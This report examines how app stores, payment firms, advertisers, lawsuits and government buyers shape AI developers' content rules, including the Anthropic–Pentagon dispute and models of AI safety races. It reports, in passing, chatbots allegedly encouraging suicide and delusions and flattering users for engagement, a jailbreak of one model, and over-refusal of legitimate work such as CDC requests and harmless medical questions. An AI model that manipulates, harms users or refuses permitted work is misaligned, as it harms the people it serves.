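Restrictions seem to have driven away small, committed groups more often than large numbers of ordinary users. These groups mattered most to specialised companies, because the restricted content was a large part of what they sold. Luka gave way within two months to people who probably made up a minority of Replika's users but provided an important share of its income. AI Dungeon may be an exception, since NovelAI grew to a size comparable with AI Dungeon's daily audience, but the filter's mistakes and the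 loss of privacy also affected players with no interest in forbidden stories.

A company's reversal of a content rule is an imperfect guide to how much business the rule lost it. Latitude and Stability AI both relaxed their restrictions partly because they had made the product worse for ordinary uses, and both kept some version of the rule. A few thousand furious customers can also scare a small company into reversing a rule before anyone knows how many would have left.

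There is little sign that users have left general assistants in large numbers over content restrictions. ChatGPT became the most widely used chatbot while largely banning mature content, and it kept growing after OpenAI shelved the adult mode. Some people surely took their erotic requests to other services, but they may have kept using ChatGPT as well. ChatGPT might still have grown faster without the ban.

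A typical restriction probably drives away fewer users than the well-known cases suggest. Journalists write about a revolt on Reddit, and researchers study it because the posts are easy to collect. A company that tightens a rule and loses almost nobody gets no coverage and has little reason to publish the figures. Nobody counts the parents who let a child use a chatbot because of its limits, although Cuban's objection assumes there are many. A fair estimate would need subscriber records from companies whose users did not complain.

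## Costs imposed by payment firms, app stores, advertisers and courts

A developer can gain users by loosening its rules and still lose money, because it relies on other companies to reach those users and collect their payments. Apple and Google distribute its app, banks and card companies process its payments, and advertisers may fund the service. Any of them can drop the developer without proving that its product harmed anyone. People harmed by the product can also sue. Most well-documented cases of commercial pressure involve websites that carry users' posts, but AI developers depend on the same app stores and banks.

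### App stores

The blogging site Tumblr had long allowed pornography. In November 2018 Apple removed its app because some users had posted photographs of child sexual abuse. Two weeks later Tumblr announced that it would ban all "adult content" from 17 December (Stampler, 2018, *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy*).

Tumblr's monthly page views fell from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019, according to Similarweb figures in PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019). That is a 29% drop, but daily views fell by only about 21%, because February is three days shorter than December. The true loss may be larger, because the ban was already in force for the second half of December.

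Tumblr defended its pornography ban as a way to attract "more types of users" and said it had been considering one for some time, according to Statista's *Porn Ban Hits Tumblr Where It Hurts*. Apple may therefore have hastened the decision rather than caused it. The ban remained after Tumblr changed owners. In 2022 Tumblr's new head, Matt Mullenweg, said that he agreed with the old policy but could not bring it back. The obstacles he named included Apple's rules and financial companies that refuse to process payments for adult sites, according to The Independent's *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography*.

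After Apple removed Tumblr from its app store over illegal images, Tumblr banned lawful adult images as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the new rule was vague and the filtering technology did not work (EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*). A company that needs to get back into an app store quickly has little time to build a more accurate filter, so this kind of pressure can lead it to block a lot of content by mistake.

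The leading nudify services reach their customers through websites, which app stores don't control. App stores also don't always use the power they have over apps. In January 2026, Grok was climbing the app rankings while regulators were opening investigations into its images of undressed strangers.

### Payment firms

OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, announced in August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit content from October. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, blamed JPMorgan Chase, Metro Bank and Bank of New York Mellon. He said that Metro Bank had closed the company's account at short notice in 2019 and that Bank of New York Mellon had rejected transfers to creators, according to The Journal (2021). OnlyFans was paying more than a million creators over $300 million a month, so a bank could cripple it by blocking those payments even if customers' cards still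 worked.

OnlyFans dropped the planned ban in less than a week, saying it had "secured assurances" from banks (Fortune, 2021). The ban would have removed a central part of a fast-growing business. According to Statista, OnlyFans expected sales through the site to rise from $2.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2022. A bank that turned it away would have lost a valuable customer, which probably helped OnlyFans negotiate.

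Civitai, a website for sharing image models, had less bargaining power. In 2025 it tried to satisfy payment companies by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and by stopping people from earning money with content that showed real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, which the site announced in May would stop serving it that Friday, leaving users unable to buy memberships or "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

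In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai urged users to buy annual memberships before card payments stopped and promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week. It expected to take cards again the following month, but in July it still had no processor. Civitai kept operating, though losing card payments must have been expensive because customers now had to take more trouble to pay.

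Some of what Civitai restricted could hurt identifiable people, such as sexual images of real women, but much of the rest was fiction that some people found disgusting. Payment companies respond to what they can see. They can easily tell that a site hosts pornography, but not that a subscriber to an ordinary chatbot used it to write a fraudulent invoice. Their pressure therefore limits sexual content much more than it limits help with crime.

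### Advertisers

Advertisers supplied 90% of Twitter's revenue when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and loosened its moderation. According to Fortune (2023), Musk met the company's council of major advertisers once, disliked its questions about the new approach and did not continue the talks.

X's advertising revenue was $4.5 billion in 2021, when the company was called Twitter. In 2025 it was $1.8 billion, about 59% lower, according to SpaceX's share-sale documents, which *Elon Musk’s Hard Sell to Advertisers Failed to Move the Needle* (2026) summarises. X's revenue in Britain fell even more steeply, by 86%, from $282.9 million in 2022 to $39.8 million in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). In its British filing, X attributed the latest decline mainly to large advertisers' concerns about "brand safety, reputation and/or content moderation", a problem it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

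Still, looser moderation can't account for all of the lost revenue. Musk swore at departing advertisers in a public interview in 2023, and some may have left because of him. But even a fraction of the loss matters. X earned $2.7 billion less from advertising in 2025 than in 2021, more than seven times the $365 million increase in X and Grok's combined subscription revenue in 2025.

X kept its looser rules despite pressure from advertisers, and in 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group, and some of its members. Advertisers began to return after Musk became an adviser to President Trump. Jasmine Enberg, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that some of the growth was "being driven by fear", as big companies tried to win favour with the administration. Emarketer forecast sales of $2.26 billion for 2025, but actual sales were about a fifth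 lower.

X's head of advertising, Monique Pintarelli, said in January 2026 that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, according to Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’*. If so, many of them must be spending far less than before, or many smaller advertisers must have stayed away. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* adds that automated buying can place a brand's advertisements on X without anyone deliberately choosing to return.

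X could defy its advertisers for three years because its owner was extremely rich. An independent company that lost more than half its revenue would probably have restored the old rules or closed. An AI companion service that expects to put off advertisers can charge its users instead.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Lawsuits can also make companies pay for harm. Character.AI has faced some of the most prominent cases, although it prohibited explicit content. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who she alleged had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including a claim that the app was a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

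Garcia agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, a court filing showed on 7 January 2026. The settlement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The parties did not disclose the terms, so other developers can't use these cases to estimate what a similar claim would cost them.

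Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without the lawsuits, because running the chatbots cost a lot and brought in little.

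Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney's $20 million bid would cover at most 40% of that debt, so a person with a new claim against the company might win in court and still collect only part of the award.

Bankruptcy can also undo restrictions that a company adopted under legal pressure. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) warns that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The company planned to auction its users' chats separately on 1 December. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and 42 attorneys general objected. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’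 data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its partners had filed a dozen by October 2026 and added four more that month. A California court is handling many of the lawsuits together.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company. It alleges that they ignored safety warnings, marketed ChatGPT to children and misled the public about its dangers. The state is asking for damages and an end to these practices, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man who killed two people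 at Florida State University in April 2025.

In September Florida went further and asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing new models without guardrails from a third party (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine, because it would affect every future product.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same wording. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide or violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data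 without proper consent and of making its models flattering to keep people using them.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A developer that has to pay for stronger safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

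These suits are only partly about permissiveness. OpenAI largely banned mature content, and its rules forbid help with violence, but the states say that its safeguards failed and that it exaggerated them. A developer that promised less might be harder to accuse of deception, but it could still face a claim that its product was unreasonably dangerous, as SpaceXSI does in Oregon over Grok's images.

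### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary by state, but in an ordinary American negligence case a claimant has to prove four things:

1. The developer owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
2. It failed to take that care, for example by releasing a chatbot that encouraged suicidal users.
3. The failure caused the harm, and the harm was a foreseeable result.
4. The claimant suffered a loss that a court can compensate.

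In a claim over a defective product, the plaintiff proves a defect instead of the second step. A state suing under its consumer protection law usually has an easier task, because it can often win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular answer caused a particular injury.

Garcia's case was fairly strong on the first and third points, because her son was a user and his conversations survived. The company could still have argued that other things led to his death, and a jury might have agreed.

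It is harder to hold a developer liable when a user harms somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the company could have foreseen it. Other cases may be harder to trace to a chatbot than this one, in which the gunman has been identified and prosecutors have his chats.

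Victims of online scams usually can't identify the scammer or show which chatbot wrote the message. Suppose a permissive chatbot helps scammers take $1,000 each from 10,000 people, or $10 million in total. One victim in ten learns who the scammer was, one in five of those can show which chatbot wrote the message, and one in four of those wins in court against the developer. Only 50 people would recover their money, and the developer would pay $50,000, or half a cent for each dollar lost. These fractions are invented, but they would have to be much higher for the developer to bear much of the cost.

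Strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care, would remove only the second of the four steps. The scam victim would still have to find out which chatbot was involved. The law professor John McGinnis opposes strict liability because, he argues in a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), courts can see the harm an AI system does more easily than its benefits, and could discourage systems that do far more good than harm.

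Ordinary liability also gives developers a reason to refuse more medical questions, including harmless ones. A patient can sue over a dangerous answer about painkillers, but a nurse who gets no answer is unlikely to sue, so lawsuits create no matching penalty for over-refusal.

### Size and delay

Commercial pressure works much faster than the courts. Civitai had three days' warning before its payment processor was due to drop it. Garcia's settlement came almost two years after her son's death, and the states' major child-safety case against Meta began in 2023 and ended in August 2026. On the same timetable, OpenAI would settle with the states in 2029.

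Levy puts Meta's settlement, which resolved claims by nearly every state, at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts what the consumer protection approach had won from Meta at $942 million. The difference matters to a developer weighing a permissive feature. By the generous estimate in the previous section, erotica might have brought OpenAI $700 million a year. A $942 million penalty would equal about 16 months of that revenue, and an $18 billion penalty would equal more than 25 years.

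Delay weakens the deterrent less than one might expect. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, paying $18 billion in three years is about as bad as paying $13.5 billion now. The bigger problem is that a start-up may not exist in three years, or may have no money to pay.

Being cut off by a payment firm or an app store hurts a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. Civitai could no longer take card payments for anything it sold, including images that nobody objected to. A large developer could lose more money, but it can bargain, as OnlyFans did, and Apple would presumably hesitate to remove an app as popular as ChatGPT.

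### Who escapes these costs

A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives away the weights has no card payments to lose, no app for Apple to remove and no advertisers. The hobbyist also has no records of how people use the model, so a victim would struggle to prove that it wrote a particular message. A court could order the hobbyist to withdraw the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep sharing copies. Pressure works better on the sites that distribute the models, as it did on Civitai. It also works on a company such as Meta, which gives away weights but has other businesses and plenty of money to pay damages.

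Foreign firms are harder to sue successfully. An American court can order a foreign company to pay, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no property in the United States and its home courts won't enforce the order. App stores and card companies have more influence than the court over such a firm, provided it sells an app or takes cards.

Small websites that accept cryptocurrency avoid the card companies, and some hide who owns them. But they lose customers, since many people will not buy cryptocurrency to use a chatbot. If a service had 100,000 customers paying $10 a month by card, and only a fifth stayed when it switched to cryptocurrency, its revenue would fall from $1 million a month to $200,000. That could still support a few people running an uncensored open-weight model on rented computers, but it would not pay for training a new model.

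## Businesses and governments as customers

Payment firms and app stores usually push a developer toward stricter rules. Large customers can push toward stricter or looser ones, and one contract may be worth as much as millions of subscriptions. Most businesses probably want a model that does its job and keeps them out of trouble. In 2026, however, the US Department of Defense insisted on using AI models for any lawful purpose and punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions.

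### What businesses pay for

Ramp's adoption figures, in which xAI trailed far behind OpenAI and Anthropic, give little sign that permissiveness attracts businesses. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so its figures describe its own customers rather than all American firms. They also can't show how revenue is divided, because a design studio with one subscription counts the same as a bank that spends $2 million a year.

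Anthropic has some of the strictest written rules, but its popularity doesn't show that businesses pay for strictness. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude's users said they chose it mainly because it suited their work. A software company that buys Claude because it writes good code gets Anthropic's rules as well, whether or not it cares about them. To separate the appeal of strict rules from that of coding ability, researchers would need two equally capable models with different rules, or a developer that changed its rules but not its model. Grok is a poor comparison because its rules were looser and, according to at least one analyst, its models were also weaker.

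Businesses have reasons to value restrictions. If a bank's chatbot insults a customer, the bank gets the complaint. It could buy an unrestricted model and add its own filter, but it would have to maintain the filter and answer for its failures. The bank's lawyers might still dislike a long list of forbidden uses in the contract, as Klyman suggested. So some businesses may want a restricted model with a contract that forbids few uses.

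Businesses also avoid suppliers that could make them lose other customers. After the government blacklisted Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These customers were worried about the consequences of dealing with Anthropic, not about anything Claude had refused to do. The developer in the earlier invented example lost business clients by loosening its rules, but Anthropic's experience shows that strictness can also drive clients away if it angers a customer they depend on.

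### Professionals whose work looks dangerous

Some business and government users need answers that a developer has good reason to withhold from the public. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. People who track outbreaks presumably have to ask how dangerous microbes spread, and someone planning an attack might ask the same thing. Anthropic says it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

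Security testers have the same difficulty. Suppose a tester hired to check a hospital's network finds a flaw and asks an AI system for working attack code to prove the flaw is real. A criminal who wants to rob the hospital could send the same request. A more accurate filter can tell a suspicious e-mail from a request to write one, but it can't distinguish between two identical requests, so the developer has to know who is asking.

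Verified access, such as Anthropic's adjusted safeguards for security and life-science professionals, is a way of finding out. A programme of this kind can work in four steps:

1. The applicant gives their name, their employer and the kind of work they do.
2. The developer checks these details.
3. It relaxes particular filters for that account and leaves them in place for everyone else.
4. It watches for misuse and withdraws the access if necessary.

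An example with invented numbers shows how identity checks could help. Each month, 99,000 legitimate users and 1,000 criminals ask a developer for attack code. If the developer refuses everyone, it turns away 99,000 legitimate users, and if it answers everyone, it helps 1,000 criminals. Suppose it instead answers only those who pass an identity check, and that 60,000 legitimate users pass, along with 20 criminals who use false papers. The developer then serves most of the legitimate demand and helps 98% fewer criminals than it would by answering everyone.

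The other 39,000 legitimate users still get refusals. They might include students, freelancers and people in countries where the developer can't easily verify their employer. Some may turn to uncensored models, which could partly explain why 10a Labs found so many cybersecurity tools built on them. Criminals can also buy access from someone who has passed the check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has described attackers using illegal resellers in much the same way.

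A developer can restrict a whole model in the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners its new Mythos model for defensive security work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

These arrangements are useful only if the restrictions hold for everyone else. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the method revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could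 find without a jailbreak. Customers had already been complaining about Fable 5's strict limits. If Anthropic was right, those limits annoyed legitimate users but did little to stop attackers, who could use a rival's model instead.

Strict developers can draw some of the best customers away from permissive ones by serving them after an identity check. A hospital's security tester, for example, has a legitimate purpose and can pay openly. If a strict developer will serve that tester, a rival with no rules can offer little extra except privacy and convenience.

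### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

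The department already had much looser terms than the public. It used a separate version of the model, Claude Gov, whose rules in January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so both bans depended entirely on the contract.

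#### What each side demanded

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

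Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a legal category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

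Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards and told military contractors to have no commercial dealings with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, the department's negotiator had sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

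#### What rivals agreed to

xAI quickly agreed to supply Grok without restrictions, according to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the day after Hegseth's announcement. It said that it had three red lines, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's published contract language was weaker than those descriptions suggest. The limit on autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the department could loosen it by changing its own policy, without asking OpenAI. The surveillance clause covered only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which Lawfare argues would allow monitoring with slight constraints. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety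 theater". His own company was losing a deal when OpenAI won one, but the contract's wording gives his complaint some support.

#### What Anthropic lost

Many government agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, cut off Anthropic's Claude or began to do so within days. The Department of Defense cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

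Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It gave these figures in a lawsuit in which a larger loss would help its case. It also assumed that all the measures would take effect, but Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ones before her on 26 March. In September, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News, said that by Anthropic's account the designation had already cost it billions in lost business.

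Most ordinary business customers could legally keep using Claude as before. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. But Hegseth had publicly told contractors to have no dealings with Anthropic, and many customers were frightened.

Consumers did not visibly abandon Claude. Its share of web visits grew quickly in the year to October 2026, which included the whole dispute up to then. Some people may have joined because they admired Anthropic's stand, but Claude's popularity for work could also explain the growth, and web traffic data don't show why people visit.

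Retired senior officers and former service secretaries also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in a personal capacity. Their opinions could matter to Anthropic's business, since developers compete for engineers as well as customers. The employees' brief suggests that some engineers at rival companies sympathised with Anthropic, but not that any of them would change jobs.

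#### How the matter stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions, and they disagreed.

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down on 27 August 2026 |
| Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked |
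| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld by two judges to one on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. The appeals court's majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused the two uses. If Lin is right about the motive, a strict company that kept quiet might only have lost its contract, but if the majority is right, the restrictions alone were enough to justify the penalty.

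On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says contractors no longer know what could get them excluded.

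The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three other major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts.

*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes a split in September between the Pentagon and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the blacklist. News reports in April had said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Evidently, a sufficiently capable model can attract parts of a government that has condemned its developer.

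### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's basic argument was that an unelected company should not override democratic authority. Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws, and the armed forces act within them, so a company that forbids a lawful operation puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, added that if Anthropic could insist on two restrictions, it might later insist on more. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

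Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have very serious consequences. This resembles an aircraft maker's warning not to fly above a certain height. The argument is strong while the model is unreliable, but it would not apply to a model that was reliable enough.

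Amodei's argument about surveillance, which doesn't depend on reliability, is that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An analyst might take a day to piece together one person's movements from public records. An AI system could do the same for everyone in a city, and a law written with analysts in mind might not forbid it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported this position in a brief filed with the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), arguing that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance and that Anthropic's limits therefore matter.

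A defender of the Pentagon could answer that Congress should then change the law. That would be better than relying on a company's policy, which the company can drop at any time. But Congress may take years, and until it acts, "all lawful uses" would permit any use that lawmakers had failed to foresee.

The two sides also disagreed about what could go wrong in a war. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officers phone it in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. No commander would want to depend on such a call. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

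Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. These findings largely address the fear of deliberate interference, but they don't fully address the fear of a badly timed refusal, because refusal training stays in the model wherever it runs, as the CDC discovered with the commercial version. That risk applies to any supplier's model that has been trained to refuse, so it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic.

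The argument from democratic authority supports the department's right to choose another supplier. Anthropic never contested that right, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to stop others from dealing with Anthropic. In April the appeals court called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" to one company and declined to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict. That reasoning supports caution about overruling the department, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was dangerous.

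### One large buyer and many small ones

The agreement Anthropic lost was worth at most $100 million a year, the same as the 5 million new users were worth in the earlier invented example. The developer in that example had to guess how many of those users only wanted fewer over-refusals, but the Department of Defense wrote down what it wanted. Anthropic could not have kept this customer by making Claude better at recognising harmless requests, because Claude's accuracy wasn't the issue.

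When a single buyer leaves, it also takes all its business at once. Ordinary users can divide their requests between chatbots, and the Pentagon could have done the same by using Claude for analysis and a rival's model for the two prohibited uses. But Hegseth insisted on the same rule for every supplier.

Loosening the rules for one buyer is in some ways less risky for a developer than loosening them for everyone. The developer can write a separate contract and supply a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, without changing the public chatbot. Schools and advertisers would never see the looser version in use. The developer may still face criticism from its own staff and the press.

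Ordinary users can punish a developer only by leaving, but a government can also frighten away the developer's other customers. A loss of even $2 billion would be 20 times the most Anthropic could have earned from the agreement in a year. A developer that gives in to such pressure is responding to a threat as well as to demand, so its decision would be poor evidence of how much the market rewards permissiveness.

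The government does not always want fewer restrictions. In February the administration blacklisted Anthropic over two limits, and in June it made the company block two models because their safeguards seemed too weak. It wanted no limits on its own lawful uses as a customer but tight limits on everyone else's as a regulator, so a developer with no rules would meet only the first demand.

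## Whether one permissive developer makes the others loosen

The Pentagon could more easily punish Anthropic for keeping its two bans because it could buy from more lenient suppliers, such as xAI. In a race to the bottom, Anthropic would have dropped the bans, and the next strict developer would have found its limits harder to defend.

Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. In most of them, developers neglect safety to finish a powerful system sooner, which could cause a catastrophe. The models need some changes before we can learn much from them about rules on erotica or insults.

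### How rivalry can reduce safety

Much of the later work builds on a short paper from Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
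3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions count.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

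When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution adds only 1 point to a score that can reach 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, team A's capability is 0.9 and team B's is 0.6.

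- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), which is 0.5 here. A wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 50%.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or half its capability. A chooses 0.45 and B chooses 0.3. A wins again, with a 55% risk.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** A can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which is 0.3. If it took any more care, B could win by dropping all its precautions. The risk is now 70%.

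The table shows the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ still at 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger because each has less reason to take precautions. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens on average one time in five when there are five teams and one in two when there are two. Cutting precautions still improves its chances just as much.

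Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capability increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The average capability gap between two teams is a third of a point, so at full enmity the leader's safety level averages a third.

Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

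### Whether more competitors make things worse

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

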